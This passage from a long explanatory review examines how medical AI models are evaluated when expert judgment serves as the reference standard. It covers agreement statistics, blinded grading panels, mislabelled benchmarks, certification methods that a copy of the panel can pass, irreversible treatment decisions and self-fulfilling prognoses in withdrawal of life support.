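The experiments show that the theory works with real networks, limited data and, in chess, real human mistakes. We can therefore reasonably expect a model trained on surgeons' decisions to avoid some of their occasional slips, but we are much less certain how much this would improve its decisions.

The biggest difference between chess and surgery is how much information the model has. The list of moves completely determines the position, so the model has all the information about the board that the players had. A referral letter doesn't fully determine the patient's condition. None of these experiments tests the case in which pooling can make decisions worse, where the expert knows something relevant that is missing from the model's input.

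Grading retinal photographs is closer to chess, because the doctor and the network both work from the image. Evidence from image grading therefore applies more to reading scans than to choosing treatments for patients the surgeon has examined.

Zhang and colleagues also had far more data, about a billion games, while Lyu and colleagues had a few hundred colorectal cancer cases. With so few cases, a model can pool fewer decisions about similar patients, and any improvement is more likely to come from pretraining. If a chess model's rating is uncertain, researchers can also have it play another 300 games without harming anyone.

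The failure at 1500 is a reason not to generalise from weaker experts to stronger ones. If Zhang and colleagues' explanation is right, a model that outperforms trainees by removing their individual mistakes may gain much less when it learns from specialists who trained together and make the same mistakes, and a test against trainees wouldn't reveal this.

Li and Cai's results suggest that a hospital may not need many correct answers. In their setting, choosing how much weight to give each of five surgeons depends on at most four unknown quantities, however large the student model is. The answers can be noisy as long as they are right on average, much like the evidence from Glasziou and colleagues' fair umpire. Stockfish can supply such an answer for a chess position in a second, but a hospital has to wait for patients' outcomes, which show only what happened under the option chosen.

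## Comparisons that use human judgment as the reference standard

Patients' outcomes can take years to appear, so many studies of medical language models use human judgment as the reference standard. Some count how often a model chooses the same treatment as a clinical team. Others ask specialists outside the team to grade both the team's decision and the model's.

### Agreement with a clinical team

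Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, studied 80 patients in Berlin with a severely narrowed aortic valve. A heart team of surgeons, cardiologists and other specialists had chosen surgical valve replacement for 24 patients and a new valve delivered through a catheter for the other 56. Nine language models then used the patients' records to choose between the two treatments, ten times per patient.

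A model that recommended the catheter for everyone would agree with the team in 70% of cases without reading a single record. Kappa, which the pelvic fracture study also used, corrects for this kind of agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate we would expect if the two deciders chose independently, each picking every option as often as they actually did. For the model that always recommends the catheter, both rates are 0.7, so kappa is 0. Kappa is negative when agreement is below the chance rate.

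When the models read the original medical reports, kappa ranged from −0.47 to 0.22. Adding a summary of the treatment guideline raised the best result to 0.40. When physicians replaced the reports with short case summaries and also supplied the guideline, the best model reached 0.63, which researchers conventionally call "substantial" agreement.

Much of the models' agreement with the heart team depended on the summaries, which physicians built from the list of patient characteristics that the team had recorded for its own meeting. The models therefore no longer had to find the important facts in a long file. A simple flowchart based on the guideline agreed with the team's decisions about as well as the best models did. The newest model in the study, DeepSeek-R1, dates from early 2025, and later models may handle long records much better.

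*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models on the cases of 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that may burst. A specialist team had chosen observation for 49 patients and treatment for 18. Each model received every case in four versions: a clinician's description, a neutral account in the patient's voice, and two in which the patient was anxious, one about having treatment and the other about going without it.

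Agreement with the team ranged from 71.6% to 80.0%, and kappa from 0.34 to 0.51. The 80.0% figure excludes seven cases in which Claude did not give a definite recommendation. The table shows the results for the clinician's description and, for comparison, those of a model that always recommends observation. The last two columns can be calculated from the published totals.

| | Agreement | Kappa | Model treats, team observes | Model observes, team treats |
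|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always observe | 73.1% | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.1% | 0.45 | 16 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 0.46 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.6% | 0.34 | 12 | 7 |

Gemini agreed with the team exactly as often as a rule of observing every patient did, but it had a higher kappa because it identified 16 of the 18 patients whom the team wanted to treat.

ChatGPT leaned towards treatment in all four versions, and Gemini only in the clinician's description. Narayan and colleagues call this over-treatment, which assumes the team was right. The team may have been too cautious, and the study has no outcomes that could show whether it was. Still, a consistent lean gives researchers a specific question to investigate, such as how often aneurysms burst in patients for whom ChatGPT recommends treatment and the team recommends observation.

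Kappa values from different studies are hard to compare, because kappa depends on how often each option is chosen. If two deciders agree on 90% of patients and each chooses surgery for half of them, kappa is 0.80. If each chooses surgery for 90% of them, the same rate of agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Like raw agreement, kappa also penalises a model for being right where the team is wrong. In the earlier example, the surgeon is right in 80% of cases and the model in 90%. If both options are equally common and errors fall evenly on each, the model's kappa with the surgeon is 0.48, while a perfect copy of the surgeon would score 1.

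### How the colon cancer model compared with oncologists

Chen and colleagues gave oncologists the same task as their colon cancer model. Both started with one line about the patient and had five turns to request details from the record and recommend a first treatment. GPT-5.2 then scored each attempt against the documented decision, as it had during the colon cancer model's training, with up to five points each for the information gathered, the treatment and the reasoning. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus 0.2 for a formatting error and 0.4 for failing to recommend a treatment in time.

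Four oncologists worked through 34 cases between them.

| | Reward | Information (0–5) | Treatment (0–5) | Reasoning (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 0.573 | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.68 |
| Trained model | 0.600 | 2.93 | 3.38 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.544 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 3.00 |

The model's advantage over the oncologists came mostly from the treatment score, which measures how closely a recommendation matched what a colleague had done. The oncologists' score of 2.91 out of 5 therefore partly reflects how much oncologists differ from one another.

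The model also had more practice, because it had trained on 665 other patients from the same hospital system. This gave it a chance to learn local habits and how to use the record search. The search was awkward because it returned the closest entry even when the record didn't contain what the user asked for.

The 0.027 difference in reward is small for a sample of 34 cases. If the model's scores varied as much on these patients as on the full test set, its average alone has a standard error of about 0.022. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as only suggestive.

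The model's larger lead over GPT-5.2, on the full test set of 142 patients, depends heavily on the five-turn limit. GPT-5.2 failed to recommend a treatment within the limit in about 17% of its attempts, compared with 1% for the trained model. The 0.4 penalty for these failures accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. Learning to finish on time is useful, but it doesn't show that the model chooses better treatments.

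### What a fresh panel repairs

A study can avoid treating the original decision as correct by asking other specialists to grade it alongside the model's. *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 consecutive cases at a hospital in Split, Croatia. GPT-5-Thinking and a DeepSeek model received the documents prepared for the hospital's lung cancer meeting, but not the team's conclusion. Two oncologists from other hospitals then graded the unlabeled decisions of the team and both models from 1 to 5.

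Unlike an agreement study, this design lets a model score higher than the team. Independent graders can recognise the original team's mistakes, and graders from another hospital are less likely to share its local habits. Hiding which decisions came from the model reduces the influence of the graders' opinions about AI.

Graders can also separate dangerous mistakes from harmless differences. In one lung cancer case, a model recommended immunotherapy for a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot without discussing the risk. The graders marked this down severely, but in an agreement score it would count the same as any other mismatch.

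GPT-5-Thinking received higher grades than the team, both in 50 cases from before the team knew about the study and in 50 from afterwards.

| | Before the team knew | After the team knew |
|---|---|---|
| Team, overall grade | 4.14 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, average of three grades | 4.90 | 4.79 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, cancer treatment only | 4.82 | 4.46 |
| DeepSeek, average of three grades | 4.56 | 4.54 |
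| DeepSeek, cancer treatment only | 4.18 | 4.20 |

The comparison is uneven because the team received one overall grade, while each model's main score averages separate grades for scans, tissue tests and treatment. When only the models' treatment grades are used, GPT-5-Thinking's lead over the team in the second set of cases shrinks to 0.12 points, with widely overlapping confidence intervals, and DeepSeek falls below the team. This comparison is also uneven, since the team's grade covers more than treatment.

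The graders also disagreed about the team, giving it the same grade in only 31% of cases before they discussed their grades. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.17. They gave GPT-5-Thinking's treatment advice the same grade in 77% of cases, yet kappa was also below 0.2. Nearly all of those grades were high, so the graders would often have matched by chance.

Even with the labels removed, graders may have been able to tell which answers came from a model. The models were told to write a structured report with a case summary, recommendations and references to guidelines, and Viculin and colleagues acknowledge that a checklist-style answer may earn higher grades. In Lyu and colleagues' blinded study, the colorectal cancer model likewise beat oncologists on completeness and readability but not on correctness. Researchers could reduce this problem by having someone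 rewrite every recommendation in the same short format before grading.

Graders who have only the documents may also mark down a surgeon who waited because the patient was frail, if the letter doesn't mention the frailty. The panel would then favour the model in the cases where the surgeon knew more.

### Which errors the panel keeps

A fresh panel can't correct beliefs that its members share with the original team. In the earlier example of 26 disagreements, the model is right 18 times and the surgeon 8. In 6 of the model's 18 correct decisions, the surgeon was following a mistaken belief that nearly all surgeons hold. A panel that shares this belief but is otherwise always right will favour the model for 12 patients and the surgeon for 14, and so wrongly conclude that the surgeon decides better.

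If the model has learned from its labels a mistaken belief that the experts and the panel share, the panel will approve both the model's decision and the expert's, and nobody will notice the error. The panel is then no longer what Glasziou and colleagues call a fair umpire. Adding more graders makes the grades more consistent, but the panel will still miss the error.

Written guidelines can have the same weakness. In *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored ten models against an expert consensus on colorectal cancer that has spread to the lining of the abdomen. Across 36 invented cases, 56.4% of the models' answers fully matched the consensus. This fell to 45.5% when the scoring also counted errors and omissions in the written explanations, so results can vary with the scoring method even when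 the reference standard is fixed.

Two surgeons checked the reference answers and agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.90 to 0.95). Their agreement shows that trained surgeons apply the consensus consistently, but not that patients do better under it. Qi and colleagues explain that the field relies on consensus because no single trial settles most of these decisions.

Where trials exist, their results can contradict accepted practice. In PRODIGE 7, adding heated chemotherapy in the abdomen after surgeons had removed all visible tumour didn't improve overall survival. A panel that believed in this treatment before the trial would have marked down a model for not recommending it.

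### When researchers replace the labels

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) show how much wrong labels can affect both training and testing. They examined MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether a model can calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from clinical notes. GPT-4 had extracted the relevant facts from each note, and scripts had then calculated the reference answers. Some errors were systematic; for example, one script counted part of a coma score twice.

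Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer without seeing the original, and generally accepted a new answer if at least four copies agreed. They estimate that at least 27% of the original test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

They then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases. The only difference was that one copy learned from the original labels and the other from the new ones.

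| Training labels | Accuracy on 887 cases, scored against the new labels | Accuracy on 50 cases that physicians calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.6% | 38.4% |
| New | 71.4% | 51.9% |

The first comparison favours the model trained on the new labels, because the training and test labels came from the same process. If Gemini consistently misapplies a scoring rule, a model that learns the same error is scored as correct. The physicians' answers are a more independent check. However, Ye and colleagues chose those 50 cases from the ones where the two sets of labels differed most, so the 13.5-point gap is larger than it would be on typical cases.

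The original labels matched the physicians' answers in only 20% of the 50 cases, so the model trained on labels of that kind was more accurate than the labels. This is weak evidence that training corrected the errors, because the researchers had picked cases in which the original labels looked wrong, and Qwen had already scored 28% on them before this training.

Wrong reference answers also made good models look worse. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower against the original answers than against the new ones.

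Ye and colleagues could find the errors by recalculating the medical scores because those scores have published formulas. No formula gives the right choice between operating and waiting, so a hospital can't audit its surgeons' labels the same way.

### Experts' preferences outside medicine

Research proposals are also hard to judge, because nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the reference standard. These researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

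Baig and colleagues kept only scores in which the researchers had strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs in the final test. They estimate that other researchers who had not taken part in the discussion would agree with the resulting preferences 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

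Discussion and the confidence filter raised agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%, before the selection by score difference. These steps probably removed careless errors, such as the misread proposals that Baig and colleagues found in the discussion transcripts, but they can't remove a preference for unpromising projects if most researchers share it. A model that was better than the researchers at predicting which projects would succeed could still score below 77%, because the test measures how well it predicts the researchers' preferences.

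### Certifying a model without known answers

Xu and colleagues try to overcome this limit with the method introduced earlier. They certify a model as better than the average expert if the lower bound on the model's accuracy is higher than the upper bound on the average expert's.

The ceiling comes from how often the experts agree with one another. Two experts always agree when both are right, so their rate of agreement is at least as high as the share of cases that both get right. Xu and colleagues assume that an expert is at least as likely to be right on cases that a colleague gets right as on cases in general. The share that both get right is then at least the product of their two accuracies. Averaging over all pairs of K experts and taking the square root gives

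average expert's accuracy ≤ U = √[(1/K²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ P(experts i and j agree)].

The sum includes each expert's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the ceiling too high when the panel is small. Xu and colleagues also use a lower, approximate ceiling that leaves those terms out.

The floor is the model's rate of agreement with the panel's pooled answer, such as a majority vote:

L = P(model and panel agree) ≤ model's accuracy.

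The model and the panel may sometimes agree on a wrong answer, and those cases should not count towards the model's accuracy. The second assumption is that when the panel is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The model then repeats the panel's error no more often than it is right when the panel is wrong. The rate of agreement therefore can't overstate the model's accuracy, because the shared errors it includes are no more common than the correct answers it leaves out.

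In 2021, Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results on language tasks. The annotators judged either whether a text was positive or negative, on a two- or five-point scale, or whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

| Task | Ceiling for the average annotator | Approximate ceiling | Highest floor for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two steps | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
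| Sentiment, five steps | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Relation between two sentences | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

The best models passed on the first and third tasks. Xu and colleagues used the approximate ceiling to calculate a confidence of at least 62% for the sentiment result and 99.99% for the sentence result, which had a much larger test set. These figures account for the limited number of test cases but depend on both assumptions being true. The models are several generations old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

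Xu and colleagues found that both their assumptions held on two tasks with known answers, in which people and models named the most common colour or shape in an image. But the researchers had trained those models on computer-generated images with known contents, so the models could not learn the annotators' mistakes. The language models in the table, by contrast, had learned from labels collected in the same projects as the test labels.

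### How a copy of the panel passes

Suppose a large group of surgeons must choose between two options for each patient. For 70% of patients, 90% of the surgeons choose correctly. For the other 30%, only 40% do, because of a shared misconception. The average surgeon is right in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75% of cases. The majority is right only for the first set of patients, so its accuracy is 70%.

Two surgeons agree when both are right or both are wrong. This happens for 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of patients in the first group and 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% in the second, or 73% overall. The ceiling is the square root of 0.73, which is 85.4%.

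Suppose a model trained on these surgeons' decisions learns to give the majority's answer every time. It agrees with the panel in 100% of cases, so its floor is 100% and by this method it counts as better than the average surgeon. But it is right in 70% of cases, five percentage points below the average surgeon.

The ceiling is valid here. A surgeon is right in 82% of the cases that a colleague gets right, compared with 75% of all cases, so the first assumption holds. The second assumption fails because the copy is never right when the panel is wrong.

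The table compares this copy with two other models that are also right about every patient in the first group.

| Model | True accuracy | Agreement with the panel | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel every time | 70% | 100% | Yes |
| Repeats half of the panel's errors | 85% | 85% | No |
| Always right | 100% | 70% | No |

The method certifies the worst of the three models and rejects the perfect one. To pass in this example, a model must repeat slightly more than half of the panel's errors, which violates the second assumption. If it repeats more than five sixths of them, it is less accurate than the average surgeon, and the certificate is false.

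Collecting more cases makes the problem worse. With 1,000 patients, the confidence formula gives the copy more than 99.99%, because it accounts only for chance variation in the agreement rates. A panel of surgeons who didn't label the training data may not help either, since they may share the misconception.

Xu and colleagues recommend using a small set of true answers, which could expose the problem. The useful cases are the ones the panel got wrong. This panel would misjudge roughly 30 of 100 patients with known answers. A model that satisfies the second assumption should be right about more than half of those 30, while the copy would be right about none. If a panel errs in only 6% of cases, researchers would need about 500 known answers to find 30 errors.

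Answers that don't rely on the experts' judgment are easiest to get when a later test can settle the question, as when a biopsy shows whether a shadow on a scan was cancer. For a choice of treatment, the true answer also depends on how the patient would have fared under the other option. Asking experts to guess that outcome would bring their shared beliefs back into the reference standard.

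## Irreversible treatments: unequal mistakes and outcomes nobody sees

Scoring decisions by how many are correct treats a needless operation and a needless delay as equally bad. If the operation can't be undone, one of these mistakes may harm the patient much more than the other. The operation also removes the evidence that would show it was a mistake.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose that recovering without surgery is worth 1.0 to the referred patient. An operation now is worth 0.7, whether or not the patient needed it, because it carries risks and after-effects. An operation after three months of waiting is worth 0.6, because the condition has had time to do damage. If the chance of recovering without surgery is s, waiting is worth on average

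s × 1.0 + (1 − s) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4s.

This is more than 0.7 when s is above 25%. If waiting ruled out later surgery and a patient who failed to recover got a value of 0, waiting would be worth only s, so it would be the better choice only when s was above 70%.

A needless operation therefore loses 0.3 (1.0 − 0.7), and a needless delay loses 0.1 (0.7 − 0.6). Suppose a surgeon and a model each decide for 100 similar patients and each make ten mistakes. The model makes eight needless delays and two needless operations, for a total loss of 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.4. The surgeon makes two needless delays and eight needless operations, for a total loss of 2.6. Both are right in 90% of cases, but the model is better for patients. Another model that made 12 mistakes, all needless delays, would lose only 1.2 and be better still, despite its lower accuracy.

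A policy can even score higher on accuracy and leave patients worse off overall. Take 100 patients who each have a 30% chance of recovering without surgery. Operating on all of them is the right choice for 70, which gives 70% accuracy and a total value of 70. Waiting is right for only 30%, but its total value is 30 × 1.0 + 70 × 0.6 = 72.

A model trained on surgeons' decisions can inherit this problem. Surgeons who operate unless recovery is more likely than not are using a threshold of 50% instead of 25%, even if they judge each patient's chances perfectly. If most of the department does this, the model will repeat the error for every patient whose chance of recovery is between 25% and 50%.

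### Why waiting has a value of its own

The idea that an irreversible choice should face a stricter test comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year, studied choices such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. The owner can develop the land now or later but can never restore it, and learns at the start of the second period how valuable the wild land is. Keeping the choice open is worth

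E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where B₀ and B₁ are the later benefits of preserving and developing the land, and E is the average over what the owner might learn. The left-hand term is the result of choosing after learning, and the right-hand term is the result of choosing in advance. The difference, called the quasi-option value, is never negative, because someone who has the information can always make the choice they would have made without it.

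For a patient with a 30% chance of recovery, a surgeon who waits three months and then decides whether to operate gets an average of 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the surgeon had to make that later decision today, the options would be never to operate, worth 0.3, or to operate in three months regardless, worth 0.6. The quasi-option value is therefore 0.72 − 0.6 = 0.12. Waiting is better than operating now only if this value is counted, because waiting is otherwise worth just 0.6.

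Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only if the decision-maker learns something from it and can still act on what they learn. If the review in three months can't show whether the patient is recovering, delay achieves nothing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay can do irreversible harm. Its example is climate policy, where warming continues while governments gather information. Delay can likewise harm a patient whose nerve is dying, which is why the threshold for waiting rose to 70% when later surgery was impossible.

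Health economists have applied the same reasoning to patients. Driffield and Smith (2007), in *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting*, treat observing a patient as a way to keep the option of starting treatment. Meyer and Rees (2012), in *Watchfully waiting*, calculate when a doctor should intervene if the patient's health fluctuates and may recover by itself. *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window* applies the idea to listing heart patients for a transplant, since a doctor who doesn't list a patient today can still do so later.

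*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support in the laboratory for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit themselves less today. This does not show whether surgeons do the same with real patients.

### The costlier mistake is harder to see

Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) points out that in Arrow and Fisher's original model, information arrives with time whatever the owner decides. Surgery is different because the surgeon must wait to find out whether a patient would have recovered without an operation.

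If the surgeon waits and the patient doesn't recover, the mistake appears in the hospital's records as a delayed operation. If the surgeon operates on someone who would have recovered anyway, the patient may do well afterwards and the operation looks like a success. In the earlier example, an audit would therefore find eight mistakes by the model and only two by the surgeon. The surgeon would score higher, although the surgeon's mistakes did nearly twice as much harm.

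Withdrawing life support is the extreme case. Everyone can see the result when doctors continue treating a patient who never wakes up. But if they stop treating a patient who would have woken up, the patient dies and the death seems to confirm their prognosis. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that nobody can learn from such an error.

### What experts thought about patients who died

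Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many of these patients might have recovered. They studied 2,391 people who were in a coma after cardiac arrest at one US hospital. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and survived to leave hospital, and 340 either left hospital still unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,431 had uncertain outcomes. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues counted the 564 as uncertain because doctors might have withheld some treatments from them too.

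Thirty-eight international experts reviewed these 1,431 deaths in video meetings of three or four. They saw a structured summary of each case with the original brain scans and brain-wave recordings, and could ask for more details from the health record. Each expert then separately estimated how likely the patient would have been to wake up and leave hospital alive if treatment had continued, on a seven-level scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

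| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | Every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 patients (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The 63.8% figure counts every patient for whom at least one reviewer saw a chance of 1% or more, so adding reviewers could only raise it. A 1% chance is also small. If all 913 patients had exactly that chance, about nine would have recovered. The typical estimate was below 1%. However, the table shows that experts often disagreed about whether a patient had any realistic chance. In 686 cases, some put the chance below 1% and others at 1% or more.

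The disagreement doesn't look like carelessness, because when experts unknowingly reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, their typical answer didn't change. They had also all seen the same presentation, so they resemble the department in which surgeons have stable but different habits.

Elmer and colleagues also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The experts rated most of them as more likely than not to recover, and none below the 25% to 50% level. But this was probably an easy test, because the presentations covered everything up to hospital discharge. The test also doesn't show whether a 5% estimate for a patient who died was accurate.

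The experts knew that the other patients had died, which may have made the deaths seem more inevitable. They had also trained in hospitals where withdrawal hides mistakes, so they may share the pessimism the study was meant to detect. Experts from the treating hospital gave slightly lower estimates than outsiders, perhaps because they shared its habits or knew its patients better. Elmer and colleagues don't conclude that individual withdrawals were wrong, since a family may reasonably stop treatment even when recovery is possible.

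Some of the patients who died may also not have had enough time to wake up. Half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up. However, doctors probably had more hopeful signs for the patients whose treatment they continued.

*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital protocol that usually required at least seven days of observation. Some patients stayed on life support despite poor test results and were still unconscious when they left hospital. The hospital followed them long term and found no unexpected late recoveries. This suggests that careful prognosis after a week is rarely wrong, but it provides little evidence about decisions made after three days.

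### How a prediction can make itself come true

Suppose 100 patients share a worrying sign, and 20 of them would recover if treatment continued. Doctors can't tell which 20, and they withdraw life support from 90 patients, who die. Two of the remaining ten recover. If a developer labels every death as "no recovery", the training data contain two recoveries in 100 cases. The model learns that patients with this sign have a 2% chance of recovery, when their chance with continued treatment is 20%.

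The developer wanted a model that predicts recovery but has trained one that mostly predicts when doctors stop treatment. The model is therefore an imitator, even though its labels look like outcomes. Schoeffer and colleagues, whose study of coma patients was described earlier, report that this way of labelling deaths is ubiquitous in biomedical research. They also point out that it is contradictory to assume past decisions were perfect when the model is meant to improve them.

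Suppose the hospital adopts the model and withdraws life support from everyone whose predicted chance is below 5%. All of the next 100 patients with the sign die. The prediction of 2% looks almost exactly right, and retraining on the new records would lower it to zero. A better model that predicted 20% would look far too optimistic.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a common measure of accuracy can miss this kind of harm. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

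One of their examples is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model to predict survival and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the worst outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These invented figures show what could happen if the two groups are the same size.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
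|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model appears to have improved because the patients it harmed were the ones it predicted would die. The proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In that setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model can't have changed any outcomes. If a model helps high-risk patients by getting them treated, its original predictions should become too pessimistic.

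The same loop can stop doctors from noticing medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that denies patients a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the machine later improved enough to save people who had received stem-cell transplants, the hospital wouldn't find out, because those patients would no longer get it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This could weaken the loop, but it would also leave less data on the affected patients.

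### Ten models with nearly the same score

Assuming that every withdrawal was correct is only one way to fill in the missing outcomes. Schoeffer and colleagues trained models on records from the same hospital as Elmer and colleagues, and in some cases on the same experts' estimates, using ten methods. They compared the models on patients whose outcomes were known and on the 1,650 from whom doctors had withdrawn life support. This table shows four of the ten methods. The last column uses a 1% chance of recovery because doctors often treat that as the threshold for considering withdrawal.

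| How the developer handled withdrawals | AUROC, known outcomes | Withdrawn patients given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Left these patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assumed none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Used the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

The usual test can't distinguish these models, yet one would support stopping treatment for half of the patients and another for almost none. For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one of the ten models gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. The model trained on the most optimistic estimates gave one patient a chance above 70%, while the one that copied similar patients gave the same patient less than 5%. For another patient, these two models disagreed in the opposite direction.

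Adjusting all of a model's predictions up or down wouldn't fix this, because the models also rank patients differently. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third according to one model and the top third according to another. Each method relies on an assumption that the data can't confirm or that is probably false. For example, leaving out patients whose treatment was withdrawn works only if they resemble the others, but doctors withdrew treatment because those patients seemed worse. Statistical corrections for such selective labels also need assumptions.

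### Scoring known and unknown outcomes separately

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose reporting two sets of results. They used data from 2,497 patients at the same hospital. For the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 726 of whom recovered, they compared predictions with the actual outcomes. For the other 1,429, they compared predictions with the average of the experts' estimates.

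They trained a family of small neural networks to minimise

error on known outcomes + λ × squared distance from the experts' average,

where λ sets how much the experts' estimates matter. At one extreme, λ was 0 and the network learned only from known outcomes. At the other, λ was 4, and known poor outcomes also counted 32 times as much as good ones.

| | Known outcomes only | Strongly aligned with experts |
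|---|---|---|
| AUROC, known outcomes | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| Brier score, known outcomes | 0.116 | 0.407 |
| Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes | 0.410 | 0.053 |

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Dividing every prediction by ten would leave it unchanged, even though a patient with a 50% chance of recovery would now appear to have a 5% chance. The Brier score detects such errors. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where recovery is 1 and no recovery is 0. Lower is better. If a patient recovers, the squared difference is 0.01 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.81 for a prediction of 0.1.

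Predicting the group's average chance of recovery, 68%, for every patient with a known outcome would give a Brier score of about 0.218. The expert-aligned model scored much worse because it gave low chances to many patients who recovered. An intermediate model, with an average distance of 0.122, scored 0.230, also slightly worse than predicting the average.

The last row of the table shows that the model trained only on known outcomes differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, while the expert-aligned model differed by about five. But most of the experts' estimates were close to zero, so a model can get close to them by giving almost everyone a low chance. Shen and colleagues found that the expert-aligned model partly did this, giving low chances even to patients whom every expert had placed above 1%.

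A model can't easily do well on both measures, because it must give the same prediction for any two patients with the same inputs. These inputs were basic facts such as age, heart rhythm, cause of the arrest and an early neurological examination. The experts also saw brain scans and brain-wave recordings, which doctors at the bedside had used in deciding whose treatment to continue. Among patients with the same inputs, those with known outcomes may therefore have had better prospects than those who died after doctors withdrew treatment.

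This probably explains much of the 41-point gap, but excessive pessimism among the experts would also widen it, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The study measures only the models' agreement with the experts when patients' outcomes are unknown, and it has no comparable expert predictions for the patients whose outcomes are known. It therefore can't show that either model is better than the experts, however good the model's AUROC is.

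Shen and colleagues present the experts' estimates as evidence of what experts believe, not as the truth. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that developers could instead predict something researchers can check, such as how experts judged similar patients. That would be useful to a doctor who wants a second opinion, but developers would have to give up the claim that their model outperforms the experts.

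Surgery offers more chances to learn than withdrawal of life support, because a patient who waits can still have the operation. If a surgeon and a model disagree about a patient for whom both options are reasonable, waiting shows whether the patient recovers without surgery, with a loss of 0.1 if they don't. Hospitals have records of many patients who waited. But surgeons tend to wait with the patients they expect to recover, so we can't simply use those patients' outcomes to estimate how patients who had surgery would have done if they had waited.

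## Past records: estimating how patients would have fared under the model

Past records give the clearest answer when the model and the doctors predict an event instead of choosing a treatment. Both predict from the data available at the time, and the rest of the record shows what happened.

### Predicting an event

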